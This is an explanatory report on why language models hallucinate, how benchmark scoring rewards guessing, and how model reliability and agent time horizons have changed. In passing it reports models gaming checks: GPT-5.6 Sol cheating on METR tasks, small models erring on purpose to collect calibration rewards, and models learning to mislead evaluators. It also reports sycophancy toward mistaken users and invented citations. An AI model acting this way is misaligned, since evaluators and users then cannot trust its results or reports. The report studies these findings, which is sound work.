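A training text contains some birthdays but not others. An idea of Alan Turing's lets us estimate how often a model will meet a birthday it has never seen, using the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If the text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%.

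Removing one mention at random has a 20% chance of removing the only mention of that birthday. A new mention from the same kind of source is much like the removed one, so about 20% of new mentions should concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A calibrated pretrained model writes dates for these people about as often as the source does, and it picks the right date one time in 365. It should therefore state a false birthday about 20% of the time.

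The birthdays a language model gets wrong are mainly those missing from its training data. The model could in principle memorise every birthday that appears there only once, but the number of such birthdays indicates how many others are missing.

The full theorem subtracts some allowances. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. With 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees a minimum error rate of 18.0%. With a million examples, the minimum falls to 7.7%. The researchers' statement that the model should err on "at least 20%" of birthdays is therefore an approximation for very large collections. They also describe an idealised model that memorises every fact it sees and guesses evenly on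 the rest. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum.

The theory fits some familiar patterns. Capital cities appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely supports the link between errors, singletons and calibration. But they also note that the theory fits invented references poorly, since models have often made up references even though the titles of books and articles usually appear in several places. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

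### Errors that more facts would not fix

A second cause of misclassification is that the model cannot represent the pattern or was badly fitted in training. The paper's example is the trigram model, used in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases. It makes the same prediction for both, though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", so it gets at least half of the completions wrong, however much text it was trained on.

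Kalai and colleagues attribute letter-counting errors to the model being a poor fit for the task. Asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counted letters by spelling words out. The two models probably had similar training data, so a missing fact is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers mention tokens as one obstacle that reasoning overcomes. Experiments on letter counting suggest that models also make errors because they fail to use letter information, which would also make them a poor fit for the task.

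The general bound gives no information about a question with one right and one wrong answer, because |V|/|E| is then 1. For multiple-choice questions with C options and no "I don't know", the researchers prove separately that the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any judge built from that kind of model can reach. This factor is 1 when there are two options.

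### Why post-training can leave guessing in place

A finished chatbot could satisfy the bound without making things up. For example, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what they cover and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never state a falsehood, but it would abstain far more often than its training text does, so its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. Vempala, a co-author, has said in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle reduce them to zero.

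The second half of the argument is that test scoring encourages models to guess instead of saying "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so a model that doesn't know the answer still gets its best expected score by always answering.

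Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI grader score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6 and one that doesn't help gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a false answer.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. When the researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from declining questions, not from having learned fewer facts.

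OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations contribute to hallucinations only indirectly. It claims that developers choose data, methods and models partly by their evaluation scores, and so tend to favour versions that guess.

### Penalties that make abstaining worthwhile

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, then answering with confidence q earns on average

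q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if q, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% the expected score is −0.2 points, and at 75% it is zero.

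| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Error penalties are old, and some school examinations use them. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses the penalty for t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and that mainstream tests should adopt this practice, since a separate hallucination test has little effect if all the others reward guessing. With an open rubric, the same model can guess in a quiz and abstain when an error would be serious. But ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a good score under open rubrics does not show that a model will judge the stakes correctly by itself.

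### Whether changed grading reduces errors

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favour a simple way of reducing errors. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. These are the results when the questions stated no penalty, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores and so accurate to about a point:

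| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With open rubrics, the checked version scored higher for all four models at every penalty. When the penalty was zero, the system picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

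This is good evidence that the grading rule determines which version looks better, but it does not show that developers would respond by building more careful models. Stating the penalty was also not enough by itself. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that always abstained would have scored.

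Changing the reward during training is a more direct test. Jiayun Wu and others tried this in 2025 by giving a model a different threshold with each question and applying the matching penalty, but the model's behaviour hardly varied with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a common training method called GRPO, which samples several responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the rescaled rewards are again +1 and −1, and the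 larger penalty makes no difference.

To keep training stable, He and colleagues left out the division and gradually shrank the rewards for high thresholds. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their trained 4-billion-parameter model abstained on more questions, from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%, still below the 90% requested.

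Training worked better for mathematics than for obscure facts. On competition problems, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones as the threshold rose, so the model mostly abstained on problems it would have got wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, the 30-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell short of the threshold by 0.368 on average, compared with 0.372 after conventional training. But its score for answering and abstaining improved from −0.309 to −0.132, probably because it answered fewer questions, not because it chose them much better. Small models get very few of these questions right, so the result may not apply to leading models.

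*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, training with penalties for wrong answers can push a model towards refusing every question. Its average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress. The paper recommends training the model to report its confidence with every answer, and applying the confidence threshold for refusing only when people use the model.

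*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some rewards for reported confidence gave small models an incentive to be wrong on purpose. The models collected the reward by abstaining, which counted as a wrong answer.

### Incentives, architecture or obedience

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a language model only continues patterns in text and has no internal measure of what it has learned, so it can't tell when to abstain. On their account, "I don't know" is another sequence of words, and better grading would change how often a model produces it but wouldn't tie it to gaps in the model's knowledge. They recommend using an outside checker. The one they built compares each claim with a structured database and blocks those it can't confirm, and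 they report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's strongest claim, that a model has no way to withhold an answer, conflicts with GPT-5-mini's results. The model declined to answer 63% of questions when asked normally and 1.5% when told to guess. He and colleagues also found that models abstained on mathematics questions where errors were likely, which should not happen if models have no usable signal of their own uncertainty. The SimpleQA Verified results are closer to what Ackermann and Emanuilov predict. A checker avoids the problem only for claims its database covers, and no such database exists for most questions people ask a chatbot.

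Ziwei Xu and others (2024) argue on different grounds that hallucination is inevitable. According to the summary in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a computable true function, and prove that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. Under that definition, "I don't know" seems to count as a mismatch whenever an answer exists, so the theorem is compatible with a model that never states a falsehood.

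Abstaining reduces coverage, a tradeoff that another branch of theory studies using abstract languages, or sets of strings. An algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang prove in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) that for some collections of languages, no algorithm can stop making errors after a finite time, but an algorithm can make them increasingly rare. These collections are artificial, so the result doesn't give an error rate for a chatbot.

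A simpler alternative to the incentive explanation is that post-trained models do what users ask. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the pretrained ones.

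Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would therefore reward invention. But Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise the rate of invented sources most on questions where the incentive to invent one is strongest, and it did not. The language model could also have been following the instruction to cite something, which would explain the results equally well. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward is the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and settling the question would require changing the reward in training.

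### Calibration and agreement after post-training

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, but later training can make the calibration worse. The best-known evidence is from 2023, when OpenAI showed that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but much less so after reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that uses rewards.

Grading by accuracy gives a reason to expect confident errors. Suppose a model's evidence gives option A a 60% chance of being correct and option B a 40% chance. The model is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if it samples its answers in those proportions, but 60% of the time if it always answers A. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 100%, and that probability no longer reflects the 40% chance that A is wrong.

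This effect is not universal: o1-preview's repeated answers on SimpleQA were roughly calibrated. Post-training can also improve calibration if the reward depends on calibration. When He and colleagues tested the 30-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks, its average shortfall from the requested accuracy was 0.130 after ordinary training for accuracy, 0.092 after training to report confidence, and 0.083 with their own method.

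Post-training can also lead a model to agree with a user who is mistaken, which researchers call sycophancy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that the people who rate replies tend to prefer those that agree with them. A penalty for wrong answers can't correct this if the rater shares the user's mistake, because the rater then penalises the true answer. Naboulsi cites a related result by Jiaxin Wen and others (2024), in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators although nobody had trained them to.

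These findings concern older models, and public errors since then give mixed evidence of sycophancy. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the false ISA allowance, which is consistent with sycophancy, though they may not have noticed the error. ChatGPT's voice mode stuck to its miscount of "seventeen" despite a correct objection.

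## How errors change with model size and over time

New models make fewer errors than earlier ones on nearly every test that researchers repeat. It is harder to say whether simple errors are disappearing, because three measures of progress have improved at different speeds: average accuracy (the share of attempts that succeed), consistency (how often repeated attempts at the same task agree), and the difficulty of the hardest task a model can complete, even if it often fails. Since 2024, the difficulty of the hardest task has increased fastest and consistency has improved least.

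The measures can also diverge as models grow. In Sato's tests of the Qwen2.5 family, the two largest models were almost equally accurate at multiplication but had different zero-error horizons. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so most evidence about the effect of size comes from smaller open models.

### Larger models without a safe range

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that making models larger does not eliminate errors on easy questions. The researchers compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, from early pretrained versions to GPT-4 and others post-trained to follow instructions. The tasks included addition, anagrams, and questions about geography and science. The researchers ranked the questions in each task by difficulty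 for people, using measures such as the number of carries in a sum.

Larger and more heavily post-trained models got more answers right, and all models did better on questions that people find easy. But models still made errors on even the easiest questions. Early models often failed to answer, while later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers often missed the mistakes. Zhou and colleagues counted any reply that didn't answer the question as avoidance, including off-topic text, so the early models weren't necessarily better at recognising when they didn't know the answer.

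Both findings now need some qualification. In Sato's tests, GPT-5.2 had an error-free range in multiplication but misjudged whether a five-digit string had an even number of 1s. People therefore can't judge where such a range ends by what they find easy. Some developers have also partly reversed the trend toward giving wrong answers instead of not answering. When GPT-6 Astra did not know an answer on AA-Omniscience, it gave a false one about half the time, whereas its predecessor almost always did.

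Size alone does not bring this improvement. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally declined to answer more often up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model made up answers far more often. The largest Llama 3 model also did badly, and in some cases the largest models made up answers more often than the smallest. Developers may post-train the largest model in a family differently from the rest, so size may not be the cause.

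A larger model may also start an answer better and then go wrong faster. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared models with a stronger one at each position in their responses. As models got larger, the gap in knowledge at the start of a response shrank by up to a factor of 7, but deterioration within the response grew by up to a factor of 39. Some of the detailed results cover models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The method also measures disagreement with a stronger model, which is not quite the same as error.

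### Accuracy over several generations

Scores on tests of factual recall have risen quickly. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly in 2024, and by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 and Grok 4 led with 39% in November 2025, just before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Five months later, GPT-5.5 reached 57%.

Part of the rise on SimpleQA comes from how OpenAI chose the questions, most of which GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had already got wrong. A later model with the same knowledge but different lapses would have scored higher. This can't explain most of a gain of more than 30 points, but it makes the first step in the series look larger than it was.

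### Whether consistency has kept up

A model can follow an instruction and then fail when someone rewords it slightly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measured this with sets of ten similar prompts. On instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5 satisfied 96% of the standard prompts but satisfied all ten versions in only 88% of the sets. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, fell from 83% to 40%. If each version had failed independently at the standard rate, the scores for all ten would have been about 66% and 16%. The failures therefore cluster on particular instructions, as the errors in Humanity's First Exam do.

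*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the broadest study of consistency over time. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They were given the 165 tasks in GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulate airline customer service. The study left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in them.

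The researchers ran each model five times on every task. They also reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked the models how confident they were in their results. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to these changes and the quality of the confidence estimates, rose much less, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

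Consistency was among the models' weakest areas. Models often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than conventional ones, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

The study's formula for consistency explains some of this. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the model behaved the same way every time. Suppose an old model has a 10% chance of success on every task and a new one has an 80% chance. Over many attempts, consistency falls from 0.64 to 0.36, although the chance of five successes in a row rises from 0.001% to 33%. Failing every time may therefore be part of the reason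 small models did so well.

The settings may also have favoured older models by adding to the variation in newer ones. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that option, so those models kept their providers' default settings. The finding that consistency has lagged behind accuracy is still credible, because Rabanser and colleagues also found a wide gap between the tasks a model solved at least once and those it solved every time.

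Other aspects of reliability did improve. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, gave confidence estimates closer to their actual success rates. But on GAIA, those estimates got no better at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the user identify which tasks it failed. The newest models also broke fewer customer service rules. Their most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong.

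### The length of task a model can complete

The most widely cited measure of how hard a task AI agents can complete comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates what agents can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself would usually take less time, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

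To estimate the horizon, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It runs each agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of human length t:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%.

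The table shows both horizons for recent models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took all the figures except GPT-5's from METR's data file in October 2026. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on that model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and METR measured them with an older set of tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
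| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

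The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so the ratio between them has not clearly shrunk. At any given time, the tasks a model completes four times out of five are much shorter than those it completes half the time. But later models' 80% horizons can exceed earlier models' 50% horizons. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 hours, and eight months later Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was longer than that.

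High reliability is much further off. For Claude Mythos Preview, the fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. Metavert puts the current doubling time at 129 days. At that rate, the 99% horizon would take about two years to reach the present 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. This is a rough illustration, because METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

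Inconsistency explains only part of the gap between the two horizons. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it completed the mixed third half the time, two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never completed. Those failures show a lack of capability, which better consistency would not fix.

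### How far to trust the time horizon

Estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements above that length as unreliable. For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June 2026, METR could not give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In METR's next broad update, in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

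The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimate of a 99% horizon is also doubtful, because it falls in the range where length hardly affects difficulty.

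The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another.

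A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained and have clear goals, and a program can usually mark them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on the use of AI in their own research. The comparison implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

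The extrapolations are estimates from other benchmarks, not METR measurements, and some of the companies' research tasks may have been impossible. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how much messy work someone can delegate without checking it. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

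### Forecasts of progress

People have mostly underestimated how fast AI would advance. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

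Ajeya Cotra of METR made a similar mistake. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

These forecasts were about hard tasks, so someone who was badly wrong about FrontierMath could still have been right about how often a chatbot would misstate a date. The forecasting record is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon stop solving harder problems, but a weaker reason to expect dependable answers soon.

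In 2022, OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a request but often mixed up how they were related, such as which was on top. The blogger Scott Alexander expected this to improve within months. Some readers disagreed, and Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* quotes one who thought the failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model". In June 2022, Alexander bet a commenter $100 that the problem would be solved within three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

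The bet used five image prompts, including one for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. To win, a model had to get at least three of the five right, with ten tries at each (Surge AI). Alexander claimed victory in September 2022 with Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluation found the pictures inadequate. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 90% chance that a model would succeed in 2023, but none did (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, 2022). DALL-E 3 and Midjourney still fell short in January 2024. ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, succeeded in time for the June 2025 deadline (Alexander, 2025).

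The commenter was wrong that the failures would last, though Alexander's "few months" was also far too short. The bet tested capability, not reliability, because one good picture in ten was enough. A model that drew each scene correctly 7% of the time would have had about an even chance of winning. The critic Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, disputed that AI had solved the general problem of building a whole from its parts.

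Image models have since produced scenes much more complex than those in the bet's prompts. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared a picture that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made of a pelican riding a bicycle with an astronaut on its back and a horse on the astronaut's back. One picture does not show how often the model gets such scenes right.

### What trends cannot show

Test makers replace tests that models have solved, so models always seem to be failing at something. AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam both left out questions that were too easy for models. Someone who read only about the newest tests in 2022, 2024 and 2026 would see models failing each time and not notice that the failures were different. Reading only about old tests would give the impression that models had solved everything.

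The steady growth in time horizons can also end. METR reports that an exponential curve fit the time horizons up to early 2025 better than the alternatives it tried. But a curve that later levels off looks exponential at first, and it is not yet possible to tell from the data where it would level off. The trend has already changed once, when growth sped up around 2024.

Public failures make trends harder to interpret. Once a question spreads online, later training data may include the question and its answer, and developers can write training examples to correct the error. This probably happened with the problem about Alice's siblings. Whole benchmarks can also leak into training data. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data included SimpleQA Verified.

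Training on similar tasks can also raise a score, even without a leak. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of METR's task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning. Developers already train for both, so a longer horizon may partly reflect practice at those skills.

Fixing famous errors can leave the overall error rate almost unchanged. Suppose a model gets 10,000 out of a million simple questions wrong, and users publicise 100 of those errors. If developers correct exactly those 100, the error rate falls only from 1% to 0.99%. Publicity can also lead to a more general fix. A model that learns to spell words out before counting their letters will do better on many words, not just "strawberry".

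Researchers can distinguish these two cases by testing models on new questions of the same kind. Google has kept most of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam private. If later models improve much more on the published prompts than on the private ones, training on the published prompts would be a likely cause. Similar gains on both would be good evidence that models had become more reliable at the skills the exam tests.

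## Whether unreliability limits near-term danger or adds to it

Unreliability reduces some near-term dangers, has little effect on others, and adds a few. An AI agent that makes frequent mistakes is less likely to complete a long plan, including a harmful one, but its mistakes can also do harm, especially if nobody notices them.

### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has n independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the whole task. The task then succeeds with probability p^n. An agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it is 99% reliable per step, and 0.6% of the time if it is 95% reliable. An agent that had to run a fraud alone for weeks would face similar odds. This is a good reason to think that unreliable agents are less dangerous than their best results suggest, at least for harms that need a long chain of successes.

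*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to time instead of steps. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%. The tasks an agent completes 99% of the time would be only about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time, and the tasks it completes 99.9% of the time about a seven-hundredth as long.

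A model that assumes a constant failure rate fitted METR's early time-horizon results about as well as METR's own curve did. Ord took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%.

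Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his revised view that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The difference between a constant and a declining failure rate matters most for long tasks. In 2025, METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close to 80% success on 15-minute tasks and 50% on one-hour tasks. An agent with those success rates would complete an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time if its failure rate were constant, but about 11% of the time according to METR's curve.

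Zhao argues that such a curve can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average failure rate is 5.5% in the first minute. After 30 minutes, about 95% of the attempts that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average rate has dropped to 1.5%, even though the rate on each task hasn't changed.

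Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, with a task whose steps a program could check. Doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared, largely because the longer version had longer lists to read. Accuracy measured on short tasks may therefore overstate p on long ones, so the true chance of finishing could be even lower than the p^n estimate.

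### Agents on real work

Tests on real work support the view that current agents can't be left alone with a whole job. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do and judges the results as it would judge an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November round met that standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results.

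The October round had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) counts that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or asked for changes to every result. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's house style to work from.

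Epoch AI had already dropped a simpler charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the result applies only to the remaining tasks, not to all of the staff's work.

Results on freelance projects are similar and improving rapidly. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, completed 15.8% of projects to a standard that a paying client would accept, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test was released. Better software around the models may account for part of the gain.

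These failures make it unlikely that a current agent could run a complex criminal project from start to finish without help. They are much weaker evidence that a person would fail if they used AI for parts of such a project and corrected its mistakes. Harmful work may also have to meet a lower standard than legitimate work. A scam message can deceive someone even if it contains a clumsy sentence, whereas an employer would reject a cluttered chart.

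### Checking the work and trying again

The compounding calculation assumes nobody corrects errors. If the agent or a checker fixes nine errors in ten, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Fixing even half the errors would raise it to 61%. Correction works best where errors are visible, as when a program crashes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 model at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. The newer models still struggled when their surroundings gave no clear feedback.

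Some harms need only one success, so a failure rate that makes an agent useless to an employer may hardly matter to someone who can keep trying. A scammer can approach many people, and an intruder may not care which of many organisations lets them in. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. For the agent with a one-hour horizon, 50 independent attempts at an eight-hour task would have an 18% chance of at least one success under Ord's original model and a 99.7% chance under METR's curve.

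Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, though. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases, METR's repeated runs of a model on one task all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Suppose the 5% average arose because attempts always succeed on one target in twenty and always fail on the rest. Fifty attempts on a single target would then have a 5% chance of at least one success, compared with 92% for fifty attempts on different targets. This limit therefore protects a particular target much better than it protects the public.

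Failed attempts can also alert people, but only if they are watching for failures. If each failure had a one in ten chance of leading to an intervention that stopped all further attempts, the agent's overall chance of success would fall from 92% to about 34%.

Failure at easy questions also reveals little about dangerous skills. Counting letters has little to do with writing software, and some models that miscount letters can write a program that counts them correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to turn down nearly half of the impossible requests in Wu and colleagues' test, but it broke into a real company's systems during one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

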